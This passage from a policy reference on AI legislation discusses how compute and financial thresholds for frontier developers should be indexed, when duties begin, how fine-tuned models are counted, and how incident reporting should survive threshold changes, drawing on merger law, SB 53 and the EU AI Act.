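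Automatic indexation works well for amounts of money. For example, companies must notify the federal antitrust agencies before a large merger. The basic threshold for this requirement stayed at $15 million from 1976 until 2000, when Congress raised it to $50 million and tied it to the size of the economy. The Federal Trade Commission has published a new figure every year since 2005 without anyone having to decide again what it should be. By 2025 it was $126.4 million.

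American banks file reports on large cash transactions. The threshold for these reports is not indexed to inflation and has stayed at $10,000 since the early 1970s, when that sum was worth more than $70,000 in today's money. Banks filed over 20 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023. The Treasury could have raised the threshold by regulation but had no duty to reconsider it on a schedule. Section 3(f) sensibly guards against the same neglect by requiring a review every two years and a published decision.

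Revenue and spending thresholds in an AI law should follow the merger model, but compute has no equally good index. A formula that raised the compute threshold fivefold a year, in line with the growth of frontier training runs, would take it from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 in two years, and would keep raising it even if later evidence showed that smaller models were dangerous.

A workable rule would let the agency raise or lower the compute threshold within limits set by Congress, perhaps 3 × 10^25 and 10^27. The agency could raise the threshold by ordinary regulation if the new one passed a test like the EPA's. To lower it, the agency would also have to send Congress its evidence and wait 60 days. The financial thresholds could provide most of the protection for small companies. A lower compute threshold would cost a start-up little if it triggered only incident reports and a short notice about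 each model. The rule would still require audits and full safety frameworks only from large companies.

### Crossing the line and dropping below it

A developer may not know at the start of a training run that its model will pass the threshold. Suppose it plans to use 8 × 10^25 operations on the cluster described at the beginning of this reference, running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed. The model improves faster than expected, and the developer decides to continue to 1.2 × 10^26. The run will pass 10^26 about six days after the planned stopping point. If the developer has two weeks from then to notify officials, the notice might arrive after the run has ended.

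The duty should therefore begin when the developer decides to exceed the threshold. SB 53 comes close to this. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a model for which it "has used, or intends to use" enough compute, so planned compute counts as well as compute already used. Under the EU's Article 52, the two weeks can start when the developer learns that its model will pass the threshold. The developer's records should show when it changed its plan, because otherwise it could claim to have decided on the last day.

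Companies need time to comply when they become subject to heavier duties. At the start of each month, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would check a developer's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A developer that first qualified as large would then have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. That is reasonable for preparing documents but too long for reporting an incident. If someone steals a model's weights during those 90 days, officials need to know the same week.

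A company can also cross the compute threshold by modifying another firm's model. SB 53 counts the original training and later fine-tuning together, but an article in Lawfare discusses whether a company that fine-tunes another firm's model has to count both. If it has to, a business like Airbnb could become a frontier developer by adapting a large Chinese model for customer service. But if only the fine-tuning counts, companies could release very capable models built on free ones without having to report. The article suggests counting both but limiting which companies qualify as frontier developers.

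The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a practical compromise. A company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, far more than a customer-service chatbot needs. This threshold would not cover a small modification that removed a model's safeguards, so officials would still need the power to designate such modifications.

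If the threshold falls, the law has to set a compliance deadline for newly covered models that are already on the market. The AI Act gave developers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 two more years to comply. That is too long for a model that officials have just identified as dangerous. Ninety days would be enough for its developer to submit existing test results and start reporting incidents. The developer could do any missing tests later.

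When the threshold rises, the main question is which duties still apply. Under section 3(f), an increase would affect only "obligations arising on or after its effective date". Suppose the threshold rises to 10^27 on 28 February 2030, and the developer of model C discovers on 27 February that someone has stolen its weights. The report is due within 72 hours, on 2 March. The developer could argue that the obligation arose only on the due date, so it no longer has to report. The bill should say that the obligation arises on discovery. American merger law avoids this kind of dispute by using the threshold in force on the day the deal closes to decide whether the companies have to notify.

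If C's weights were stolen in April, its developer would not have to report the theft, because C would no longer count as a frontier model, even though the weights would be as useful to a thief as in February. A better rule would end C's routine reports and audits when the threshold rises but keep the duty to report serious incidents for as long as anyone uses the model. It would also require the developer to keep the old test results for the rest of the original retention period.

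Under a relative threshold, a model could drop out of the reporting system whenever a competitor trained a larger one and come back when officials corrected an estimate. Legislators could prevent this by keeping every covered model in the system for at least two years. B's developer would then know how long to keep its reporting staff, and officials would have eight quarterly summaries to compare.
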